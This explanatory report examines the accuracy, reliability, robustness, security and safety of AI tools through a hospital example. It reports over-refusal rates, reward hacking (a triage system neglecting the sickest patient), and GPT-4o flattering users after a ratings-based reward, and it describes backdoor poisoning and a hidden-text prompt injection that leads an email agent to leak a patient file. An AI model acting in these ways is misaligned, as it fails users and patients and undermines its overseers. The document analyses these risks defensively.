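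Most of these duties fall on the provider of the finished system. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) points out that a company building a regulated product on another developer's language model has to protect the product from adversarial attacks, while the model's developer mainly has to supply documentation. This probably understates the developer's part, since *Regulating AI Agents* describes separate rules for protecting the model itself. But the company may still be responsible for weaknesses in a model that it cannot retrain, though it can control the software around the model.

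The hospital can take on such duties too. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), notes that an organisation running a system can become a provider under the AI Act if it changes the system. A hospital that wants to retrain the tool on its child patients' records should therefore ask its lawyers first.

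The label given to a problem also determines who in an organisation works on it. Data scientists test robustness and security staff manage passwords, and neither team does much of the other's work. Unless somebody assigns adversarial examples to one of the two teams, each may assume the other is dealing with them.

### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

An attacker who cannot reach the finished model may be able to poison its training data. Crude poisoning makes the model worse in general, so the developers will probably notice. A *backdoor* is harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

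A backdoor is a dormant fault that somebody planted on purpose. It works because training rewards a model for fitting whatever examples it gets. If some of them pair a rare trigger phrase with a bad response, the model can learn this pairing without getting any worse on examples without the phrase. An ordinary accuracy test does not contain the trigger, so the hospital could test the model on 10,000 patients and find nothing wrong.

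Language models are exposed to data poisoning because they learn from huge numbers of public web pages, some of which anyone can edit. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, attacking a large model would require an unrealistic number of poisoned documents, because larger models train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also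 on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and data. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times with each number, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers checked for gibberish by measuring *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

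The attack did not work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
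| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The last row is calculated from the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens. For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the number of documents needed by a factor of about 600.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in other experiments too. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack needed almost the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it scored similarly to an unpoisoned model on standard tests.

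Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker has more places to plant documents but doesn't need to plant more of them. This is plausible, but they tested no models above 13 billion parameters, and leading developers train much larger ones. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and subtler behaviours may take more poisoned documents to teach.

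The study's biggest gap is that it did not test whether a backdoor planted in a raw language model would survive the further training that developers use to turn the model into a helpful assistant. Earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

A data set can be 99.9998% clean and still contain enough poison to compromise a model, so a percentage is a poor way to specify its purity. Knowing where each document came from is more useful. ETSI requires developers to record how they obtained public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. With the web address and date of each document, they can at least check whether a reported attack affected their data.

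### Stolen models, leaked records and suppliers

An attacker can sometimes extract secrets just by using a system. In *model inversion*, the attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, membership alone would reveal a patient's diagnosis.

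The model itself can leak in the same way. Suppose the hospital's risk score were a simple weighted sum of 20 readings plus a constant. A rival could work out the 20 weights and the constant from 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores, because each query gives one equation. Copying a more complicated model takes many more queries, so limiting how many each customer can send helps. ETSI gives such limits as an example of how to protect a model that outsiders can query. Showing only alarms would also slow the rival down, but doctors may want the scores.

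Stealing the model makes other attacks easier. An attacker with a copy can test a million altered inputs on their own computer, where the hospital cannot count or block them.

Many organisations get their model from a supplier, along with any weaknesses it has. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash of the model components they release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If an organisation's copy produces the published hash, nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, but the training data may still have been tampered with. ETSI also requires organisations to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. This can expose an exaggerated accuracy figure but will probably miss a backdoor. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing,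 assess the risk and add safeguards.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the hospital lets a language model read referral letters and patient records, draft discharge letters, and send emails. One referral letter contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to email the patient's file to an outside address. If the model follows them, the hospital has suffered a *prompt injection* by an attacker who never logged in to anything.

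In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older problem, an attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for a name, and a badly written website passes it on to the database. Programmers can prevent this with "parameterised queries", which send the website's own command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

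The hospital's software joins its own instructions and the referral letter into one text, from which the language model predicts the next token. Nothing in this process reliably separates instructions from data, so David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Developers can make the attack less likely to succeed by training the model to prioritize the hospital's instructions, marking the letter as data, or trying to detect suspicious text. Blocking known phrases is the weakest of these methods, because an attacker can reword the request. Suppose better training reduces the success rate from 20% to 1% per letter. An attacker who sends 300 such letters still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

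A different kind of remedy is to limit the model's permissions. If the model cannot send email outside the hospital, no file can leave by email, even if the hidden text fools the model every time. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so the hospital can check it like any other access rule, without predicting how the model will respond to text it has not yet seen. David C relays a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside doctor cannot open other patients' records, so a model reading that doctor's letter should not be able to either.

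Even with restricted permissions, hidden text could make the model leave an allergy out of the discharge letter, and a doctor would have to catch the omission. The restrictions can also make the model less useful, since the hospital may have bought it to combine outside letters with internal records. Training and permissions work well together, because training reduces how often attacks succeed and permissions limit the damage when they do. Logs also help, since attackers usually need several tries and failed attempts to use a tool can reveal them. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

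### What the UK code and the ETSI standard ask for at design time

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, covering stages from design to the disposal of old models and data. The code is voluntary. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply with it and "should" for recommendations.

The UK government wrote the code as a basis for an international standard. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The government has promised to update its code to match the standard. The design provisions of the January 2025 code and the December 2025 standard are already almost identical, so one table can cover both.

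| What the design provisions require | What the hospital and its supplier would do |
|---|---|
| Document the problem and the security risks when deciding whether to build | Ask whether a simpler tool that needs less patient data would do |
| Design for attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | Decide what happens when a reading is implausible or the tool is down |
| Keep an audit trail of models, data sets and prompts | Record which version of the model scored each patient |
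| Assess external components and providers | Examine a ready-made model before building on it |
| Grant only the permissions that the functions require | Let the tool read laboratory values but not change them |
| Analyse threats, and repeat the analysis when a setting changes | Revise the threat model before connecting the letter-writing model to email |
| Manage the risk from functions that nobody needs | Turn off image input if the tool only reads text |
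| Tell operators and users about threats that the developer cannot resolve | Warn doctors that hidden text can affect a draft |

Some of the most specific advice is only a recommendation. Organisations "shall" analyse threats, but the provision that names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference uses "should". Designers "should" also make human oversight possible. This becomes a requirement only if the organisation relies on oversight to control a risk, and it must then also build and maintain the technical measures that make the oversight work.

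The standard contains no numerical thresholds. It requires designers to make systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but does not specify which attacks or how strong they may be. It also states that a higher level of risk will remain after organisations apply their controls, and it lets operators consider the cost of a control. Two suppliers could therefore both claim to follow the standard after preparing for very different attackers. Before buying, the hospital should ask each supplier for its threat model and its list of unresolved threats.

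## Safety: why the other four goals do not guarantee it

An AI tool can harm patients even when nobody has attacked it. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) distinguishes security from safety by intent, classing malicious harm as a security event and unintended harm as a safety accident or incident. He defines AI safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI.

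*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them. Whether a risk is acceptable is a social judgement, and Habli wants the people who bear the risk to take part in making it. Acceptability also depends on the alternatives. A treatment with a one in 20 chance of a serious complication may be acceptable to a patient who would probably die without it, but to hardly anyone else.

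The ISO definition that NIST uses is based on dangerous states instead. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Engineers call such a state a *hazard*. One hazard in the hospital is that a patient is getting worse and nobody who could treat them knows. This leads to harm only in unfavourable circumstances, for example if the illness progresses quickly and no nurse passes the bed. The hospital can't control how quickly an illness progresses, so it tries to prevent the hazard.

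Nancy Leveson, an MIT aerospace engineer who has worked on accident prevention since the 1980s, also bases her approach to safety on hazards. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper on health care, defines safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable. Leveson gives probability little weight because the accuracy of calculated risks is controversial for complex systems. This is reasonable for rare disasters, since there are too few to estimate their probability well. But a hospital that screens 10,000 patients a month can estimate the common harms fairly well, and it would be odd to ignore those estimates.

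### Two models that each miss 40 patients

Suppose the hospital can choose between two models for its screening tool. Each finds 160 of the 200 ill patients and raises 490 false alarms. Of the 200, 60 have a life-threatening form of the condition and 140 have a milder one. One in four patients with the life-threatening form will die if the tool misses them, compared with one in 200 of those with the milder form.

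| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Life-threatening cases missed | 4 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Milder cases missed | 36 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Expected deaths a month | 1.2 | 9.0 |

Model Y is between seven and eight times as deadly, but none of the usual measures shows it. Even the total cost is the same for both models, 2,490 units, because the formula in the accuracy section counts every miss as 50. Both could also be equally reliable, robust and secure. Model Y's flaw might be accidental. For example, its training data might have included few of the worst cases because those patients went straight to intensive care, which keeps its records in a different database.

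Weighting severe misses more heavily helps, but the right weight depends on what happens after a miss. Suppose nurses on regular rounds notice 90% of the severe cases that the tool missed, because these patients look very ill, and 10% of the milder ones. Expected deaths with Model Y then fall from 9.0 to 0.9 a month, fewer than with Model X on a ward without rounds. If both wards have rounds, Model X is still the better choice, with about 0.3 expected deaths a month. A supplier who has only the model cannot calculate any of these figures.

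### Why a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe

Leveson illustrates the same point with a gun. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping centre is just as reliable and very unsafe. She concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. Her claim about reliability is too strong, since reliability always refers to stated conditions, and desert sand may jam the gun. It would be more careful to say that reliability depends on whatever affects the gun, while safety also depends on whether anyone could be shot.

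According to Habli, an AI system's surroundings include other software, devices such as scanners, the physical environment, the people who use its outputs, and social conditions such as a staff shortage. For example, a hospital that buys the tool because it has too few nurses also has fewer people to notice when the tool misses something.

Safety is harder to establish for general-purpose models. Habli writes that their developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose or context, which leaves little basis for testing safety before release. The developer can inspect the training data but does not know the wards where the hospital will use the model, and the hospital cannot inspect the data.

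### The Turing guide's claim as an argument

Written out as an argument, the Turing guide's advice to pursue the other four goals for the sake of safety might read:

1. A system does harm only through wrong outputs, broken requirements, attacks or unexpected conditions.
2. Accuracy limits wrong outputs, reliability limits broken requirements, security limits attacks, and robustness limits the effects of unexpected conditions.
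3. A system with all four qualities therefore functions safely.

The guide never states the first premise, and it is more cautious than this argument because it also calls for testing and "adequate mechanisms of oversight and control" and warns about learning systems that pursue the wrong objective. Still, a team with a checklist of four goals may well assume it has dealt with safety once it has ticked all four. Whether that assumption is right depends on the first premise.

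### Accidents in which every part did its job

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) gives the clearest counterexample, an accident at a chemical plant in England, which it takes from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

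Nothing in this plant was broken. The computer read the signal correctly and followed its instructions, nobody attacked it, and low oil in a gearbox is an ordinary event. The first premise of the argument is therefore false, because a system can do harm while every part works as specified. Once somebody has thought of this sequence of events, it is easy to fix the problem by having the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

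Leveson has also studied accidents in space flight, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Some engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and apparently nobody at the software reviews knew about it. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines when it began to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the surface. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

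This explanation is likely but not certain. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* calls it the most probable cause and notes that there were no data from the descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a review board also considered other causes plausible, including a loss of control and terrain that the lander was not designed to handle.

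*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) says that the legs and the software "performed correctly", which slightly overstates the case. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (Leveson) notes that the software also had to guard against a premature touchdown signal. The software therefore broke a general requirement, although nobody had written down the particular signal it needed to ignore.

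Leveson examines five accidents in that paper and says that in all of them, except perhaps the Titan launch, the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. A defender of the four goals could classify the accidents differently.

| Accident | What went wrong | Goal that arguably covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Software from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's faster build-up of horizontal speed | Robustness |
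| SOHO, 1998 | An edited set of commands left a necessary function switched off | Reliability |
| Titan/Centaur, 1999 | A wrong number in a file set the measured roll rate to zero | Accuracy |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | A ground file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones | Accuracy |
| Mars Polar Lander | The software took a false signal for a landing | Robustness |

The spacecraft are therefore weaker evidence against the four goals than the chemical reactor. Defending the four goals is still difficult, though, because only the accidents showed which conditions the software should have been robust to. Ariane 5 had two computers for guidance data, so that one could take over if the other broke. Both shut down, as designed, when they received the same unexpected value. The value came from a function that served no purpose after lift-off. Tests against the Ariane 5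 requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of those requirements.

Leveson cites a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

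In a 2012 MIT Press interview carried by MIT News, Leveson explained why engineers came to equate reliability with safety. They could test older electromechanical machines exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining causes of accidents were worn-out parts and operators' mistakes, so more reliable parts meant fewer accidents. Nobody can test software in all its possible states, so design errors survive into use. The same is true of a learned model with 20 numerical inputs.

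### Could a complete specification close the gap?

A natural reply to the reactor case is that the plant's specification was bad, and that a good one would have prohibited the computer from adding catalyst without enough cooling water. On this view, a system that reliably met a complete specification, including everything it must not do, would be safe by definition. Reliability would then include safety, and safety would not need to be listed as a separate goal.

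The reply is logically sound and contains useful advice. Leveson found that standards and industry practice often forbid requirements that state what software must not do, although most safety requirements are easiest to write in that form. A requirement such as "never stop the engines before the lander is on the ground" would at least have prompted someone to ask what could make the software stop them early.

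For a learned model, however, people don't have the specification. Habli uses the term *under-specificity* for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specifications that developers work with. The hospital cannot write down which readings mean danger, but it can write a very general requirement, such as "no patient with this condition waits more than an hour for treatment". This covers every case, but the tool cannot meet it alone, because treatment also depends on doctors, beds and drugs. To turn it into requirements for each part, the hospital has to work out how the parts might interact to delay a treatment. That is a safety analysis, so under this reply the hospital still has to do one, only by another name.

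Even a good list becomes outdated. Leveson mentions that infection-control procedures effective against most viruses worked less well against Covid-19. A hospital that followed them perfectly would have been reliable by its own specification but less safe than the year before.

Safety does not require a complete list of what could go wrong. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

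### When the reward is the wrong specification

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a numerical score, the *reward*, for how well it did. Training makes high-reward actions more likely. The reward is a specification, and the system may find a way to score well that its designers would not have approved.

Suppose a hospital trains a system to decide whom a doctor sees next, with one point for every patient seen within a four-hour shift. Most patients need 15 minutes, but one seriously ill patient needs two hours. The system earns 16 points if the doctor sees only the quick cases, but nine if the doctor treats the seriously ill patient and eight quick cases. It will therefore learn to leave the sickest patient in the waiting room. The system may estimate treatment times accurately, behave the same way every day, cope with unusual shifts and resist every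 attacker, but each of these qualities makes it neglect the sickest patients more consistently.

The designers could make the seriously ill patient worth more than eight points. But a patient who needs three hours would have to be worth more than 12, and somebody would have to foresee that case too. A fixed rule that the sickest go first is better, as long as the system cannot influence who counts as sickest.

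Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like agreement, so a model can earn good ratings by agreeing with them. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

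Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it anyway. This is OpenAI's own account, and because the company changed several things at once, nobody outside can tell how much the ratings contributed. Some of the flattery was probably inaccurate, since a model that agrees with everyone will agree with false statements. But an accuracy test would not count encouraging an angry person to resign on the spot, because that is not a factual error.

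### Safe without being accurate or reliable

At the level of the model, the other four goals are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Suppose a very cautious version of the screening tool scores only the 4,000 patients it can classify with confidence and sends the other 6,000 to a nurse. If its specification requires a score for everyone, it fails 60% of the time. It is also not robust, because it returns no score whenever a record looks unusual. Yet it may be safer than a tool that always produces a score.

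However, the cautious tool is safe only because of the nurses, who would have about 200 extra patients a day, or 33 hours of work at ten minutes each. If the hospital has nobody to do this work, the 6,000 patients wait unseen and the tool is dangerous. Stopping is also not always an option. Leveson contrasts a nuclear power station, which can rely on shutdown as a main safety measure, with an aeroplane in flight, which often cannot.

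Suppose a language model drafts discharge letters of 20 statements each, two of them false on average, and a doctor checks every letter. A doctor who catches 95% of the false statements misses an average of one per ten letters, while a doctor who catches half misses one per letter. The model is equally inaccurate in both cases, but the first doctor's letters contain a tenth as many false statements. The accuracy requirement therefore applies to the model and the doctor together, not to the model alone.

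People can also be "unreliable but safe", the phrase Dulac and colleagues use for operators who prevented an accident by ignoring the prescribed procedure. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, by contrast, the operators followed their instructions and contributed to the 1979 accident.

These cases show that a system can be safe even when its model is not accurate, reliable and robust. In each case, however, somebody else had to supply those qualities, so the cases do not show that a hospital can do without them altogether. Only a system that cannot hurt anyone is safe without them. A tool that suggests names for cats, for example, may fail on all four goals and still be safe.

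### Removing, blocking and limiting hazards

A hospital needs to find its hazards before it chooses protective measures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of Leveson's work, starts from the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. For an alarm, asking about delay might lead them to consider the doctor who carries the pager into an operating theatre.

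The method can find dangers that arise without any part failing. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 thesis on partly automated high-speed trains in Japan, included in MIT's list of system-safety publications, describes a scenario in which nobody detects a passenger between the train and the platform doors at departure. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has also taught the method for systems with AI components in a webcast (SEI, 2026). The method still depends on its users' imagination and knowledge of the system, and it cannot prove that they have found every danger.

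Leveson prefers removing a hazard to making it rarer, and treats limiting the damage as the last resort. Her example is a nurse who connects a feeding tube to the wrong line. The hospital can buy connectors that do not fit each other, write a procedure for connecting tubes, or install something that detects a wrong connection in time to reverse it. Different connectors cost more than universal ones, but she thinks the accidents may cost even more. The designers of the screening tool have similar choices.

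| Measure | How it works | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the hazard | The system cannot get into the dangerous state | The tool may add patients to the doctor's list but never take anyone off it |
| Interlock | One action is impossible until a condition holds | The software accepts no lactate value without its unit |
| Fallback | A simpler process takes over | If a patient has no score after 30 minutes, their name goes to a nurse |
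| Human override | A person can overrule or stop the system | A doctor can treat a patient whatever the score |

The fallback needs a timer separate from the tool, because a crashed tool cannot report its own crash. An added protection can also create a new hazard. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

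Backups add less safety when they tend to fail in the same cases as the original. If a second model also misses 20% of ill patients, and its misses are independent of the first model's, both will miss only 8 of the 200. But if both learned from the same records, they will probably miss many of the same patients, and the number missed by both could be close to 40. Leveson reports that experiments have refuted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

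### How well people check machines

Most of these measures rely on a person in the end. People who work with automated advice tend to accept it even when it is wrong, and to overlook problems it omits. Researchers call this *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 45%.

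The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the figures measure how radiologists react to errors, not how often they encounter them. The figures still raise a concern about the discharge letters, because a doctor who would notice a wrong dose in a colleague's letter may miss it in a draft that is usually right. Better models could make this worse, because a checker who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

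People who notice a problem also need a reliable way to report it. Before a Titan launch in 1999, an engineer at the launch site noticed that the rocket showed a roll rate of zero, although it should have registered the Earth's rotation. She left a voicemail for the manufacturer's office in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. Two engineers in Denver heard the message and telephoned the supervisor, but they never spoke to the engineer who had left it. The rocket took off with the wrong number in its software, and the loss exceeded $1.2 billion. Earlier checks had also missed the error because an independent team had tested default values instead of the real ones, and the quality staff had confirmed only that the form had all the required signatures.

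Hospitals have similar weaknesses. A 2025 report by John Thomas, Leveson and two colleagues, listed by MIT, examined health software, including decision-support tools, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Recurring problems included late or unused feedback, too few resources for oversight, and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for. An override button does little good if doctors who often use it never hear from anyone who could change the rule.

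The hospital can improve the checks by asking the nurse for a judgement before showing the tool's score, so that the score cannot influence the judgement. It can also test the doctors' checking by planting false statements in draft letters. If the doctors catch 60 out of 100, the hospital knows roughly how much protection the checking provides. It also has to record the 40 they missed and correct them before the letters go out.

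## Pursuing the five goals together: dependencies, conflicts and minimum levels

Pursuing the five goals jointly means setting them for one version of one system under the same operating conditions, and checking how every change affects the other goals. Otherwise, a supplier could report accuracy for its newest model, reliability for last year's version, and security from tests run with safeguards that the customer's staff have since switched off. All three results might be true, although no system in use has all three qualities.

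Anthropic sells one language model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Their weights are identical, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks. The gap is only about two standard errors, so its true size is uncertain. Anthropic also tested the model with and without the standing instructions (the *system prompt*) of its consumer app.

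| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the app's instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| With the app's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

No single product achieves both 99.53% and 0%, the better figure from each column. Even the second row differs from what customers get, because Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

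### How the goals depend on one another

An accuracy figure is only as trustworthy as the records used to calculate it. Suppose the hospital's tool misses 40 of 200 ill patients, and somebody changes the recorded diagnosis to "healthy" for 30 of those 40. The tool still finds 160 ill patients, but the records now show only 170, so measured recall rises from 80% to 94%. Repeating the accuracy test would not reveal the change, because the test uses the altered records.

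Reliability helps with security because tampering is easier to notice in a system that otherwise behaves steadily. If an intruder suppresses 150 alarms in a month, the drop will stand out when the tool normally raises between 600 and 700, but not when the monthly number already varies between 400 and 900. Robustness in turn supports reliability, because conditions are bound to change over a long enough period.

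Safety depends on the other four goals. Suppose the hospital wants no more than 25 ill patients a month to go unnoticed. The tool misses 40, and nurses on their rounds notice half of those, which leaves 20. This figure is based on the assumptions that the paging service delivers the other 160 alarms, that recall does not fall when records are incomplete, and that nobody has suppressed alarms or altered the test data. If the paging service loses one alarm in ten, another 16 patients depend on the nurses, who notice eight of them. The number of unnoticed patients rises to 28, which is above the hospital's limit, although the model is as accurate as before.

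NIST's statement that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" holds for the pager, because making the model more accurate doesn't help if its alarms never arrive. It is too strong as a general rule, since the nurses on their rounds catch some of the cases the model misses.

### Fallbacks and availability

A system that stops or switches to something simpler when it meets a dangerous case protects people but is less available to those who need it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate trade-off of this kind in Fable 5. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check users' requests and pass risky ones to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August 2026 it retrained the biology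 classifier, which reduced the number of biology-related requests passed to the less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous content but gives no figure for how much it misses.

When Anthropic launched the model, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the system blocked a biologist's questions nearly every time. A minimum level for availability should therefore apply to each important group of users as well as to the average.

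A fallback can also affect safety. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers and fallbacks switched on, it found minor regressions on several measures of behaviour, because the fallback model behaved slightly worse. That model was also less able to help with anything dangerous, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and Anthropic then pauses the conversation when it blocks a request. A hospital must also choose between a weaker service and none. If its screening tool switches to a simpler rule without a warning, doctors may trust the score as much as before, whereas they would notice a missing score. The hospital can keep the simpler rule if it clearly labels the scores that rule produces.

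### Over-refusal

Suppose the hospital's language model has to draft a discharge letter for a patient who took an overdose, and it refuses because the notes mention a lethal dose. The refusal protects nobody, and a doctor has to write the letter instead. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. It happens because models trained to refuse harmful requests can learn to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants.

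Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. They measured how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones, with other language models as judges. These are five of their results on a benchmark called OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely | Models here that do better on both |
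|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Qwen, Falcon |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | None |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | Llama, Qwen, Falcon |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | None |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were practically uncorrelated (−0.03). Frequent refusal does not guarantee safety, since Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still answered 12% of toxic ones unsafely.

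However, *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier study of 32 leading models in which safety scores and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.89. The difference may come from the choice of models. A poorly trained model can do badly on both measures, and a few such models would hide a trade-off among the rest. The judges also matter, because Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges often disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes a particular model more cautious.

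The two rows for Fable 5.1 are better evidence on that point. The app's instructions prevented 4.86 unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones. If both errors are equally bad, the instructions are worth having when at least about one request in 15 is harmful. If an unsafe answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, that threshold falls to about one in 700. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic graded strictly and counted as harmful many answers that discouraged drug use but included some practical detail. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off on cybersecurity tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

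Better training data can reduce over-refusal with little loss of safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested models trained on responses that explain the problem with a harmful request but leave out the refusal. These models refused fewer harmless prompts and showed no consistent loss of safety on tests with deliberately tricky wording.

### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses. They used two data sets in separate runs: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning.

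| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The smaller, seven-point loss with SafeChain is less certain because one of the three tests is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and three of those problems account for nearly half of the drop.

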